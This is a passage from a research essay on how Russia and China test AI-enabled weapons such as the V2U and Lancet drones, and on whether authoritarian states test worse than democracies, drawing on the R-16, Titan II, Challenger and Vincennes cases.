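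Rubicon is not very independent either. It belongs to a defence ministry directorate for research and special projects. In *Russia's Unmanned Systems Forces Become Wildcard in Moscow's Military Modernization*, Parfonov (2026) writes that this directorate also signs the development contracts for most types of drone, buys them and plans their modernisation. The headquarters of the Unmanned Systems Forces, a new branch of the military, only collects the units' requests and plans purchases and repairs. The directorate that chose and paid for a drone therefore also controls the best-known unit that tests it. It does not build the drones, so it can reject a bad one more easily than a manufacturer could, but doing so would mean admitting that it had chosen the wrong design.

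Other organisations also select or test drones. In August 2025 the arms maker Kalashnikov and Project Archangel, a volunteer training network, agreed to evaluate designs by independent developers and choose some for mass production. In February 2026 Dmitry Rogozin, the former head of Roscosmos, announced that the BARS-Sarmat drone centre would test new equipment and ways of using it, as 112.ua reported. None of these accounts describes a common standard for drones, so a developer whose drone fails with one organisation may be able to take it to another.

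### What Russia says about testing

In 2022, Russia adopted a policy document on developing and using AI weapons, the "Concept of Activities of the Armed Forces". But most of what outsiders know about Russian policy comes from papers Russia has submitted to the United Nations.

In a position paper of June 2026, the Russian Federation (2026) lists ways to keep AI weapons under human control. They include limiting the types of target and the area and duration of an attack, training the operators, and "testing in real operational environment". The list also includes an operator's ability to intervene, but each government decides which methods to use. Under this policy, a government could count a thorough test before launch as human control even if nobody could stop the weapon afterwards.

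It is unclear whether a "real operational environment" means a test range with realistic jamming or the front itself. In an earlier and more specific submission, from 2025, Russia recommends comprehensive tests at every stage of a weapon's life, criteria for deciding when it is ready, and continuous monitoring by an operator who can call off the mission. But it describes these only as measures a state "could" take, and sets no minimum number of trials or maximum error rate.

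Both papers also object to some of the terms that testers would need. The 2026 paper calls "reliability, explainability and traceability" subjective and inappropriate for the international discussion, although it lists greater reliability among the methods of human control. Russia may object only to other countries turning these words into legal standards, but a government that rejects reliability as a shared category will find it hard to compare test results with anyone else.

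Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to determine whether a new weapon would be illegal to use. Russia says it carries out these reviews under its own procedures, according to the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026). In a June 2026 paper, Russia correctly notes that the article does not explain how to conduct a review or require anyone to publish the result. A lawyer reviewing a drone that selects its own targets would need to know how often it confuses civilians with soldiers, but outsiders cannot find out whether Russian reviewers ask for that number.

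A draft AI law that Russia published in March 2026 would introduce risk categories and state certification from September 2027, but it explicitly exempts defence, so it is unlikely to improve weapons testing.

### From the workshop to the front

For some wartime drones, CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes almost the reverse of the Soviet order of trials, acceptance and production. Engineers and volunteers build a drone in a small workshop, soldiers try it in combat, and if it works, the state pays to standardise and mass-produce it.

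The Molniya, a cheap attack drone made of foam and plywood, followed this route. Reports of its use at the front first appeared in May 2024. The government later financed more production and put the company Sudoplatov in charge of it. In September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 version.

All the mass-produced versions have simple machine vision. An operator finds a target on the video and locks onto it, and the software keeps the drone pointed at that patch of the image, even if the radio link fails. The software follows movement and contrast and cannot distinguish a tank from a tractor. The operator identifies the target, so testers mainly need to find out how often the software loses it or switches to something that passes in front.

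Combat records could answer this question very well. A complete record of 2,200 similar launches would establish the success rate to within about two percentage points, whereas the Sarmat's five known flights leave an uncertainty range of 80 points. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student research project for the UN's disarmament institute, reports that by 2025 Russia was collecting video, flight data, strike results and figures on individual operators on a large scale. But a record of hits and misses can show how good the software is only if it separates software errors from jamming, bad weather and poor flying. It must also include the failures, which are difficult to record when a drone disappears from the screen.

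The Lancet is a more expensive drone from a more conventional developer, the Kalashnikov-linked company ZALA Aero. A Lancet operator has described switching on a feature called "Ira" that takes over in the last part of an attack. CSIS traced the name to IRRA, ZALA's software for civilian drones, which looks for faults in energy equipment and the edges of fires and floods. Civilian flights give ZALA many hours to find ordinary software bugs, but they are a poor test of target recognition in war because pipelines, unlike many military targets, are not camouflaged or protected by decoys.

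ZALA says that Lancets have hit fast-moving Ukrainian naval drones, and it has published film of the attacks. Ukrainian specialists who studied the film told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a human's steering than an algorithm's. Their opinion is not conclusive, since they were judging from a video, but the film is weak evidence in any case because a manufacturer can publish the hits and leave out the misses.

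ZALA has also reportedly retrained the Lancet's software on larger and better sets of images. Each retraining produces slightly different software, which may recognise a new type of vehicle but become worse at recognising an old one, so a careful developer repeats the old tests every time. The drone maker Kronshtadt sells a retraining system called Mushtra-E, which collects images from the user's own drones, validates them, retrains the software and loads the new version. Fast retraining helps when the enemy keeps changing its camouflage, but if developers test the new version on images from the same flights they used to train it, the results will look better than they should.

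There is little evidence of how widely Russian units use Mushtra-E, and Kronshtadt's other promises are a reason for caution. The company has advertised swarms of cooperating drones since 2021, but CSIS found no sign that anyone has fielded them. By August 2025, industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy.

Russian specialists have noticed that commercially developed products bypass the old rules on their way to the front. In *The New Look of the Weapon System*, published in a Russian defence economics journal, Burenok, Lavrinov and Babkin (2026) write that troops have no legitimate basis for using these products. They add that nobody attaches importance to this during the war, but that it could sharply slow weapons development in peacetime. They want rules for accepting such products into service and a separate state programme for buying them. They also warn that some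 informal suppliers have become profitable businesses that do not always compete honestly, so a drone may reach the front because its maker is good at selling it.

These drones are not clearly the product of rushed programmes. Soldiers use some of them before any formal acceptance, so the military has reordered the usual steps. But their developers had no known deadline, and an army that is losing people every day has a military reason to hurry. The closest thing to a deadline is the schedule for expanding the Unmanned Systems Forces, and Parfonov found that the expansion was ahead of schedule in 2026. The expansion could push the directorate to accept drones early to equip the new units, although there is no known case of this.

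### The V2U

The V2U is a small Russian attack drone that probably chooses its own targets. It carries up to 3 kg of explosive for about 40 to 60 km. Ukrainian military intelligence described it in June 2025, when Russia was using it on the Sumy front. The agency said the V2U could search for and select targets autonomously (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The agency also found that the drone carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, an American computer module for robots and other machines that process images.

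V2U drones recovered in June and July 2025 had modems for mobile phone networks, through which an operator could have sent instructions. CSIS reports that those recovered in October and November had no modem or other means of communication. This is the strongest evidence of autonomy, because once launched, such a drone can only follow a route loaded in advance or act on what its own sensors detect.

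This is much better evidence than the incident CSIS uses to illustrate the drone's behaviour. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after encountering a group of vehicles and civilians, then circled and attacked together. CSIS takes this as proof that the drones chose the target. But the V2Us recovered over the next two months still had modems, so an operator could have redirected the group. Ukrainian intelligence has also indicated that an operator can fly the V2U through its camera feed, according to Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*.

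The modems may have been part of a trial. Developers could have watched the drone's pictures, compared its choice of target with a human operator's, and removed the modems once they were satisfied. This would be a sensible way to introduce an autonomous weapon. Alternatively, Ukrainian jamming may have made the modems useless, and the developers may have removed them without learning much from them. The recovered parts fit both explanations.

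CSIS reports that the V2U drone runs YOLOv5, an openly available program for finding objects in pictures. YOLOv5 draws a box around each object it detects and gives the box a label, such as "truck", and a confidence score. Developers train it with thousands of labelled pictures and set the score above which the drone will act. If they set it high, the drone will often fly past its targets, but lowering it will make the drone attack more of the wrong things.

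Calibre Defence points out that a well-trained drone should recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers because they look unlike anything else. But both armies carry soldiers and supplies in ordinary civilian vehicles, which a drone could hardly identify as military unless it saw uniformed soldiers getting in.

A test result from one place may therefore mean little in another. Suppose, using invented error rates, that the software picks out 90% of military vehicles and mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for military ones. About 30% of the vehicles it selects will be civilian on a road where one vehicle in 20 is military, rising to about 69% where one in 100 is. A developer who had tested the same software only near the front would badly underestimate the danger in a town behind it.

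If Ukrainian engineers have recovered the trained software intact, they could measure its real error rates by running it on pictures of known vehicles. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Engineers cannot tell from the hardware alone which pictures the developers used, how many trials they ran, what error rate they accepted or whether a lawyer reviewed the weapon. Sometimes even the hardware is uncertain. According to TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin*, no independent laboratory has publicly confirmed reports that the Molniya contains the same Nvidia module.

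The recovered drones show how quickly the design changes. Besides removing the modem, the developers have built a petrol-powered version with a range of over 100 km and a reconnaissance version that lands by parachute. Each change can make earlier test results less reliable. A petrol engine, for example, probably shakes the camera more than an electric motor, and objects in blurred pictures are harder to recognise.

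Combat is also a poor way to test a V2U without a modem, because the drone cannot transmit what it attacked and the explosion destroys its camera and computer. The developers would learn about a mistake only if another drone observed the attack or the attack became public. The reconnaissance version is much more useful for testing because it can return with its recordings.

The error rate cannot be worked out from civilian casualties either, because a civilian death could result from a software error or from an operator's choice. The Lieber Institute's article cites UN figures of 577 civilians killed by short-range drones in 2025 and describes Russian operators deliberately hunting civilians with drones under full human control.

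Analysts disagree about how autonomous Russian drones have become. The Lieber Institute's article treats them as semi-autonomous, with people making the final decisions. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* notes that drones with machine learning generally still need some communication with an operator, who identifies the target. This describes the Molniya and probably the Lancet, but is hard to apply to a V2U with no modem.

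If the late-2025 V2U selects its own targets, its use contradicts part of Russia's stated policy. The 2025 submission recommends that an operator be able to monitor a weapon and order it to stop, which is impossible with a drone that has no radio. Russian officials could still argue that the drone's limited range and preset target types amount to human control. They could also cite a definition Russia gave the UN, in which a lethal autonomous weapon is a fully autonomous unmanned device "other than ordnance". A drone that explodes on its target is arguably ordnance, so it might not count as a lethal autonomous weapon.

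### What China requires on paper

China's regulation on testing military equipment, which took effect in February 2022, divides testing into three stages: performance tests, which check a weapon against its specification; operational tests, in which troops use it under realistic conditions; and assessments that continue after units have received it. The third stage suits AI-enabled weapons because their software changes after delivery. But the regulation covers equipment in general, and there is little public evidence of how the army applies it to software trained on data.

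Chinese specialists have been fairly open about their doubts about military AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles about AI and warfare. The specialists who wrote them, many connected with the army or the defence industry, thought that China still faced serious technical obstacles, including poor military data, vulnerable networks, inadequate sensors and the difficulty of testing and evaluating AI. Some also doubted that commanders could trust systems whose decisions nobody could explain, and feared that a malfunction might escalate a crisis.

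The articles show that Chinese experts understand the problem, but they don't prove that the army has failed to solve it. All of them predate mid-2024, and an engineer who complains about inadequate testing may want more resources for their own laboratory. The articles do suggest that a Chinese officer can publish on why military AI might be untrustworthy, as long as the discussion stays general.

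China's position on human control sounds stricter than Russia's but would prohibit very little. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, China proposed treating a weapon as unacceptable only if it was lethal, operated without any human involvement, could not be stopped, killed indiscriminately, and learned by itself in ways that exceeded human expectations. Even a V2U without a modem would probably fall outside this definition, because nothing suggests that its software keeps learning in flight.

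In November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Grantland and colleagues describe this too broadly, as an agreement about autonomous weapons. In February 2026 only 35 of the 85 countries at an international summit signed a declaration on military AI, and China declined. Grantland and colleagues think China declined because the United States did, but this is doubtful because China had also declined to support the previous summit's document in 2024, which the United States endorsed.

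### Chinese weapons and claims

The direct evidence about Chinese AI weapons consists mostly of announcements, research papers and purchasing notices. Grantland and colleagues mention software for coordinating swarms of drones and "robot wolves", and a combat vehicle, presented by the state arms company Norinco in early 2025, that uses the Chinese AI model DeepSeek. They describe these systems as untested in combat. They also quote a 2020 Brookings Institution report, according to which outsiders cannot judge the maturity of Chinese AI weapons with high confidence. Chinese systems have certainly improved since then, but the public evidence about their trials has hardly become better.

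Some published claims would be of little use to a tester even if they were true. Researchers funded by the Chinese military announced that an AI system for designing warships' electrical systems was "100 per cent" accurate and ready for engineering use. The significance of that score depends on how many tasks the system attempted and how difficult they were. Another Chinese team used DeepSeek to work through 10,000 battlefield situations in 48 seconds, a job that would supposedly take human commanders 48 hours. At more than 200 situations a second, nobody can check the answers as they appear. Their quality also depends on whether the simulated enemy behaves like a real one.

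Purchasing records are more useful because the Chinese army publishes them to buy things, not to impress foreigners. In 2025 CSET researchers examined almost 2,900 notices of AI-related military contracts from the previous two years. The winners included many private companies and universities as well as the traditional state arms firms. Like Russia, the army therefore buys from suppliers with little experience of military trials, though it starts with a tender rather than a volunteer's workshop. The notices show what the army wanted and who promised to supply it, but not whether the product passed its tests, and they leave out the most sensitive purchases, which are secret.

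### The Rocket Force cases

Corruption investigations have raised doubts about how honestly Chinese suppliers and officers report on their equipment. In July 2023 Xi replaced the commander and the political commissar of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear missiles. The same month, the military's Equipment Development Department asked the public for information about corrupt purchasing since October 2017. Li Shangfu, who ran that department from 2017 to 2022, lost his post as defence minister in October 2023. In June 2024 the Communist Party expelled Li and Wei Fenghe, a former commander of the Rocket Force, over bribery.

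The investigations continued. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including Wang Houbin, whom Xi had appointed to lead the Rocket Force after the 2023 dismissals. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the country's most senior general, who had been responsible for equipment before Li.

The official charges concern bribes and disloyalty and do not identify a falsified test. The most specific claims about faulty weapons come from a January 2024 Bloomberg report, which cited anonymous people familiar with American intelligence. They said some missiles contained water instead of fuel and some silos in western China had lids that would not open properly. The first claim could apply only to liquid-fuelled missiles, a minority of China's force. No one has publicly confirmed either claim.

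If true, the story about the lids is the more worrying of the two for testing, because an inspector can find a jammed lid by trying to open it. Either nobody tried, or somebody did and signed the papers anyway. Bribes could influence Chinese acceptance tests much as gifts once influenced Soviet military inspectors. Cheating would be even easier with target-recognition software, because a supplier could choose favourable test pictures and the weapon would look normal on parade.

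In September 2024 China's Rocket Force fired an ICBM into the Pacific, its first such test over the open ocean in more than 40 years, and the missile reached its target area. One success shows only that at least some of the force's equipment works. The purges may lead officers to check their weapons more carefully, or to hide faults they might be blamed for.

They have also disrupted purchasing. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) found that the combined arms revenue of China's largest weapons companies fell by 10% in 2024, and Norinco's by 31%. SIPRI attributed the fall to corruption allegations that led officials to postpone or cancel major contracts. This could delay new weapons, but also leave more time to test them.

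### Unofficial talks on testing

Chinese specialists have helped write a fairly demanding list of testing practices. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises a paper that American, Indian, European and Chinese experts completed that December after nearly two years of work. They met in a "track 2" dialogue, in which academics and former officials talk without committing their governments. Russians attended earlier meetings as part of an international delegation, but CNAS does not list them among the experts who completed the paper.

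The paper contains 22 recommended practices. Several apply directly to weapons like the V2U:

- Testers should use data from conditions as close as possible to those in which the weapon will operate.
- They should include rare and extreme situations and check that the weapon can fail safely.
- They should look for new hazards before the military moves a weapon to a different setting or when conditions change significantly.
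- Governments should consider common standards for investigating serious incidents, and should publish parts of their testing procedures.

The Chinese participants' agreement shows that a shared technical vocabulary is possible and can include some of the terms that Russia rejects at the UN. Neither the agreement nor any public record shows that the Chinese army has adopted the practices. Russia has not agreed to publish anything, and in its June 2026 paper it insists that any exchange of information about military AI must be voluntary.

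### A war and a test range

*Advanced military technology in Russia*, written in 2021 by Bendett, Boulègue and colleagues, predicted that Russia could gain an edge in training AI if it tested the technology in combat. At the time, Russia's main experience came from Syria, where engineers had accompanied the troops to try out new systems. The war in Ukraine has since given Russia far more pictures, jamming and enemy countermeasures to learn from than China could produce in an exercise.

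Combat data has gaps too, though. Commanders send drones where they need them, so some situations come up thousands of times and others never. Nobody can repeat a failed attack in the same weather with one thing changed to find out why it failed. Chinese engineers can do this on a test range as often as they like. They can also place civilian cars beside military lorries and count every mistake without anyone being hurt. But they have to guess how an enemy would hide, jam and deceive, and a range commander who wants a successful demonstration can choose assumptions that make the test easy.

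China might learn something from Russia's war. Recovered V2U drones contain Chinese motors, batteries and carrier boards for their computers, and the suppliers may hear which parts fail. But CSIS found that less than 9% of the AI-related components in recovered Russian drones came from Chinese companies, while more than half came from American ones. Reports of broken motors would also do little to help Chinese engineers judge target recognition. For that, they would need Russian video and strike records, and there is no public evidence that Russia has shared them. Even those records would mostly show fields and villages in eastern Ukraine, so they would be a poor guide to a war at sea around Taiwan.

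## Do authoritarian governments test weapons worse than democracies?

Authoritarian governments probably hide more weapons failures than democracies do, and their leaders can overrule test procedures more easily. That doesn't show that they test worse overall, and no known study compares failure rates across enough programmes to settle the question. The United States has also skipped tests to meet a deadline, let people weld beside a fuelled missile and launched a spacecraft without telling the people in charge that engineers had objected.

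### The case against authoritarian states

The best-known recent version of the claim is about China and covers AI in general, not just weapons. Drexel and Kelley (2023) argued in a *Foreign Affairs* commentary, *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, that the danger of AI accidents is greatest in China. Both worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

Drexel and Kelley argue that officials suppress bad news because reporting it could end their careers, so a small problem grows. Censors then keep the resulting accident out of the news, and the public never demands better safety. Drexel and Kelley call this "disaster amnesia" and think it explains why Chinese people are so optimistic about technology. In a survey published in 2022, nearly four in five Chinese respondents expected AI to do more good than harm, compared with 35% of Americans. The Chinese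 government also wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, and a country trying to catch up usually takes more risks than the leader.

Most of the paper's examples come from public health and industry. Chinese officials covered up the SARS outbreak of 2002 for about four months. In the 1990s, local officials hid evidence that people were catching HIV by selling blood, and many later won promotion. In 1996, while China was hurrying into the satellite launch business, a rocket hit a Chinese town and killed an unknown number of people.

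In CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), Drexel and Caleb Withers concluded that AI catastrophes had an "outsized likelihood" of starting in China. An American government commission on AI similarly expected Russia and China to field AI-enabled weapon systems that had been tested less rigorously than comparable American ones, according to Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021).

For weapons, the argument comes down to four claims about authoritarian states:

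- Subordinates hide faults from their superiors.
- One leader can override the procedure.
- No press, court or legislature can force the government to disclose a failure.
- The leader's wish for prestige sets the dates.

Drexel and Kelley's point about catching up is separate from all four, because a democracy that had fallen behind would face the same pressure. The Soviet Union was both authoritarian and behind in ICBMs when Marshal Nedelin refused to drain the R-16, so that case can't show which factor mattered more.

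### How good is the evidence for each claim?

There is good evidence that Chinese officials falsify safety figures. China gives local governments annual limits on accidental deaths, and the economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang found in 2017 that reported deaths were suspiciously often just under the limit. These were mostly civilian accidents, but an officer whose weapon fails has a similar motive to hide it. Whistleblowers in China also have essentially no protection and seldom manage to raise public awareness, Kelley said in Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*.

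In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans argued that rulers of states with weak institutions tend to ruin their nuclear scientists' work by meddling in it. Iraq under Saddam Hussein is one of his examples. He contrasts it with China under Mao, where senior officials gave the nuclear scientists some protection from politics, and which exploded its first bomb in 1964. His evidence therefore supports a claim about dictatorships with weak institutions, not about all dictatorships.

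Research on "coup-proofing", the steps rulers take to prevent military coups, leads to a similar conclusion. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge found that rulers who feared a coup promoted officers for loyalty, restricted training, kept decisions at the top and discouraged units from communicating with one another. Their armies fought badly as a result. South Vietnam's army suffered from these practices much more than North Vietnam's, although both governments were authoritarian. Some Iraqi units fought better late in the war with Iran, after Saddam relaxed his controls over them.

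Talmadge studied battles rather than weapons trials, but the same practices would probably spoil a trial. A realistic trial needs several units to work together and compare the faults they find. It also needs an officer willing to reject a weapon the ruler likes, and promotion for loyalty makes such officers rarer.

The best-known research on forced disclosure concerns famine. The economist Amartya Sen argued that no functioning democracy with a free press has had a major famine, because newspapers report hunger and voters can remove a government that ignores it. Famine is much harder to hide than a failed weapon, though, and democracies also keep military secrets. Drexel and Kelley show that publicity alone can achieve little. After two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in 2011, the wreckage was buried, and although public anger led the Chinese government to announce reforms, these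 had a limited effect on safety.

The evidence is weakest for the claim that authoritarian governments sacrifice safety to meet dates chosen for prestige. It consists mostly of individual stories, such as that of the R-16, and political dates can also make officials more careful. The economists Huihua Nie, Minjie Jiang and Xianghong Wang reported in 2013 that Chinese coal mines had fewer fatal accidents during the annual meetings of provincial legislatures. Local officials presumably wanted to avoid embarrassment during the meetings, though part of the drop may have come from closing mines or hiding deaths.

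Parts of the case against China are also out of date. In the 2023 interview, Drexel described Chinese writers on AI safety as somewhat peripheral. But Carnegie Endowment (2025) described a network called CnAISDA, which represents China in international discussions of AI safety and advises the government. Its members include a former deputy foreign minister, China's only winner of the Turing Award for computer science, and an adviser to the State Council. These are not peripheral figures, although the network's exact relationship to the government is unclear.

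China also requires developers to pass a security assessment before they release an AI product to the public. *Red Lines*, another CNAS report (Remler, 2026), describes these rules as a means of political control rather than safety in the Western sense. They still show that the Chinese state can enforce a test before release when its leaders want one.

According to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), China's leaders have moved back and forth between control and growth in AI policy since 2017, depending on how they saw the country's technology and economy. The same party was in power throughout, so the type of government can't explain these changes. However, this evidence concerns civilian AI, and the army may behave differently.

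### The Titan II fire near Searcy

The closest American parallel to the R-16 disaster happened on 9 August 1965 in a missile silo near Searcy, Arkansas. The silo held a Titan II ICBM with full tanks but no warhead, and civilian workers were strengthening the site against a Soviet attack. At about 1 p.m. the silo filled with heat and smoke, and 53 of the 55 men inside died, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas entry *Titan II Missile Accident (1965)*.

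Air Force investigators concluded that a welder had hit a hydraulic line with his rod and that the spray of fluid had caught fire. Gary Lay, a 17-year-old on his first day at the site, was one of the two survivors. He testified in Washington that nobody had been welding on his level that day, and he blames a short circuit (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, 2015). The newspaper puts the weld on level 2, where Lay was standing, but the encyclopaedia puts it on level 3, in which case he may not have seen the welder.

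The investigators also criticised the silo's poor ventilation and its lack of alternative exits or a separate power supply for the lift. Two men got stuck in a narrow part of the only ladder and blocked everyone behind them, according to Time's *Disasters*, published within days of the fire.

The missile did not explode, but it might have. The fire cut off the power, which stopped the air conditioning, and the silo had warmed to 80°F (27°C) by ten that night before it began to cool. The oxidiser in the missile boils at about 70°F (21°C).

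None of these accounts mentions a deadline. According to Time, the site had already been out of operation for nearly six weeks, so keeping the missile fuelled served no defensive purpose. Draining its tanks would have removed the risk of a much larger explosion, although it would not have saved the 53 men, who died from the smoke of a hydraulic fire. The Air Force accepted that risk without the pressures present in the Nedelin disaster, an approaching anniversary and a marshal beside the missile, so political pressure is not the only reason people work around fuelled missiles.

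The two governments behaved very differently afterwards. The Soviet public had to wait more than 28 years to read about the R-16 explosion, whereas American newspapers had interviewed survivors of the silo fire and begun to name the dead by the next day. On 11 August the Air Force announced that it had stopped similar work at the other silos after finishing 21 of 54, according to the press reports collected in US Deadly Events' *1965 — Aug 9, Titan II ICBM silo fire leading to workmen suffocation*. NZPA-Reuter's *53 Die In Missile Silo Explosion* reported that President Lyndon Johnson had ordered a full investigation. The contractor's insurer expected to pay the families more than $1 million, and a survivor quoted in ARGenWeb's *Silo Fire Casualty List* remembered a year of court proceedings.

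American openness had limits. Anthony (2018) argues in *The Sleeping Giant*, a history thesis, that officials understood the dangers of the Titan II sites but refused to inform workers and neighbours properly. Eight months before the Searcy fire, an accident occurred at a nuclear-missile silo in South Dakota. The airmen's names are still blacked out in the Air Force report used for Press Enterprise's *Details of South Dakota nuclear-missile accident released*.

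Publicity did not make the Titan II safe to work on either. A propellant leak in Kansas killed two airmen in 1978. In September 1980 a falling tool punctured the fuel tank of a missile near Damascus, Arkansas, the same missile that had survived the Searcy fire. It exploded a few hours later, killing another airman. These accidents had different causes from the fire, so they don't prove the Air Force had ignored the findings from Searcy.

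### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, where cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals. Like Soyuz 1, the shuttle was not a weapon, but the decision to launch it is one of the best documented in any country.

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, opposed launching below 53°F (12°C). Their managers agreed at first, then changed their position. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, the officials who approved the launch did not know that the engineers still objected, and did not clearly understand that Rockwell, another contractor, thought ice on the launch pad made it unsafe to fly. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched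 if they had known all the facts. It also found that NASA had played down the problems with the joint in briefings and reports for years.

Bad news failed to reach the top in a democracy, even though no engineer there risked prison. The Soviet system did better in one respect, since the state commission that approved the Soyuz 1 launch already knew the spacecraft had many faults.

NASA was under pressure to reach 24 shuttle flights a year, a target with no basis in engineering. After years of research, the sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected a common conclusion that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule. AHRQ PSNet's 2005 summary of her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* instead lists as causes that separate parts of the organisation kept knowledge to themselves and that its culture made it easy to live with unwelcome test results. Vaughan used the term "normalization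 of deviance" for the way each flight that survived a damaged seal made the next one seem more acceptable.

The commission, Congress and the press examined the *Challenger* accident in public, yet NASA made a similar mistake with another shuttle. Vaughan's *NASA Revisited* recounts that foam broke off and struck the shuttle on every mission, and that NASA repeatedly classed this as an acceptable risk without a proper hazard analysis. In 2003 a foam strike destroyed *Columbia* and killed seven more astronauts. At a lunch after that inquiry, a woman told Vaughan in tears, "I can't believe we did this again," according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (2025).

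Disclosure clearly does not guarantee that an organisation will learn, but it let outsiders recognise the repeated mistake. NASA also did not get to judge itself, whereas Ustinov in effect did after Soyuz 1.

### American weapons that skipped tests

The V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft that tilts its rotors to take off like a helicopter, was rushed in the strict sense. One of its known dangers was vortex ring state, in which a rotor descends into its own turbulent air and loses lift. The developers planned 103 tests of this but, under schedule pressure, carried out only 33. In April 2000 an Osprey entered this state and crashed, killing 19 people. The programme manager said meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than doing all the testing they could. Altogether, four crashes during development killed 30 people, according to Scharre.

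This is stronger evidence of haste than anything known about the Sarmat or the Uran-9, mainly because American auditors could count the missing tests and publish the number. The deadline also came from a democratic institution. American programme managers depend on the annual budget, so they have a reason to show progress before the next funding decision. Soviet designers had less of this pressure because their funding was long-term.

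Some American weapons have failed even though nobody seems to have rushed them. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, blames the way the military buys software. Contractors usually write down the requirements, design the software and build it before letting soldiers or sailors try it, and by then a basic change is too expensive. Ding contrasts this explanation with two older theories, one that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are very complex and react very fast, and another that a well-run organisation can prevent them. Ding objects that both mainly concern what happens after the military has received the software.

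The main example is the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Its Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported it descending, as an attacking fighter would. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had argued fiercely for a display showing whether an aircraft was gaining or losing height. Without one, operators had to compare successive readings themselves during a battle.

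The tests were too easy as well. Congress's auditors found that crews could work out roughly where and when a mock attack would come, and what kind it would be. The auditors had done their interviews before the airliner was shot down, so hindsight did not influence the answers. The navy's investigation report mentioned the captain more than 70 times but never mentioned RCA. Soviet investigators had similarly blamed a crew for the Plesetsk explosion of 1980.

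Ding found the same pattern in the Patriot air-defence system. In Iraq in 2003, three of its 12 engagements involved friendly aircraft, and three airmen died. The Patriot had already had trouble telling friend from foe in training, but nobody had fixed the problem properly.

Ding makes a good case that early decisions contributed to these accidents, but can't say whether American testing is better or worse than Russian or Chinese testing because all the cases are American. This is partly because Ding could not get comparable interviews and archives elsewhere. If the theory is right, test results depend more on how early soldiers get to try a weapon than on their country's form of government. By that standard, Russia's Rubicon drone units have an advantage because they are in direct contact with their manufacturers.

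### The cuts to the Pentagon's test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. The office approves the plans for realistic trials of major weapons and reports the results to Congress as well as to the defence secretary. It is the clearest institutional difference between American testing and Soviet testing under the state commission.

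In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and to end its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant work that the law did not require, and he expected to save more than $300 million a year. Democratic senators objected that the cut would leave troops with weapons that nobody had tested properly.

The order did not remove the office's legal duties, so about half as many staff had to oversee more than 200 programmes. The services also kept their own test agencies. The effect on reliability is still unknown, because a shortage of testers can take years to show up in how weapons perform. But the cut shows that an elected government can quickly weaken an independent check without repealing the law behind it.

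American testing of AI was not strong before the cuts. In 2019 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, judged the Pentagon's methods "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI applications were safe and performed properly. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the United States is lowering its safety thresholds to adopt AI faster, and that doing so may put it at a disadvantage against China. If so, believing that rivals test less could lead the United States to reduce its own testing.

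### What a list of disasters leaves out

A list of famous accidents is very weak evidence of how often a country's weapons programmes fail. The R-16 and *Challenger* are well known because they ended in disaster, and few people remember hurried programmes that worked. Secrecy can also hide both successes and failures.

The numbers in this example are invented. Three countries each have ten famous weapons accidents:

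| Country | Programmes | Serious accidents | Accident rate | Share that becomes public | Famous accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 10 | 5% | All | 10 |
| B | 200 | 40 | 20% | A quarter | 10 |
| C | 800 | 40 | 5% | A quarter | 10 |

A historian with only the three lists would think the countries equally dangerous, but programmes in country B fail four times as often as those in A or C. Knowing how much each country hides would let the historian distinguish A from B, but not B from C, which hide the same share and differ only in how many programmes they run.

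Neither the number of fatal accidents nor the number of weapons programmes is known well for the Soviet Union. The CIA counted 150 to 200 weapons in development at any one time. If each took ten years on average, there were 450 to 600 programmes in three decades. Five fatal accidents would then be about one per 100 programmes, but the true rate could be several times higher if most accidents are still secret.

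The same problem affects the argument about haste. Soviet programmes had so many deadlines that a historian can find one near almost any accident. To measure the effect of haste, a researcher would also need to examine unhurried programmes that failed and rushed ones that went well, such as the jet fighters of 1946, which were ready for their parade on time.

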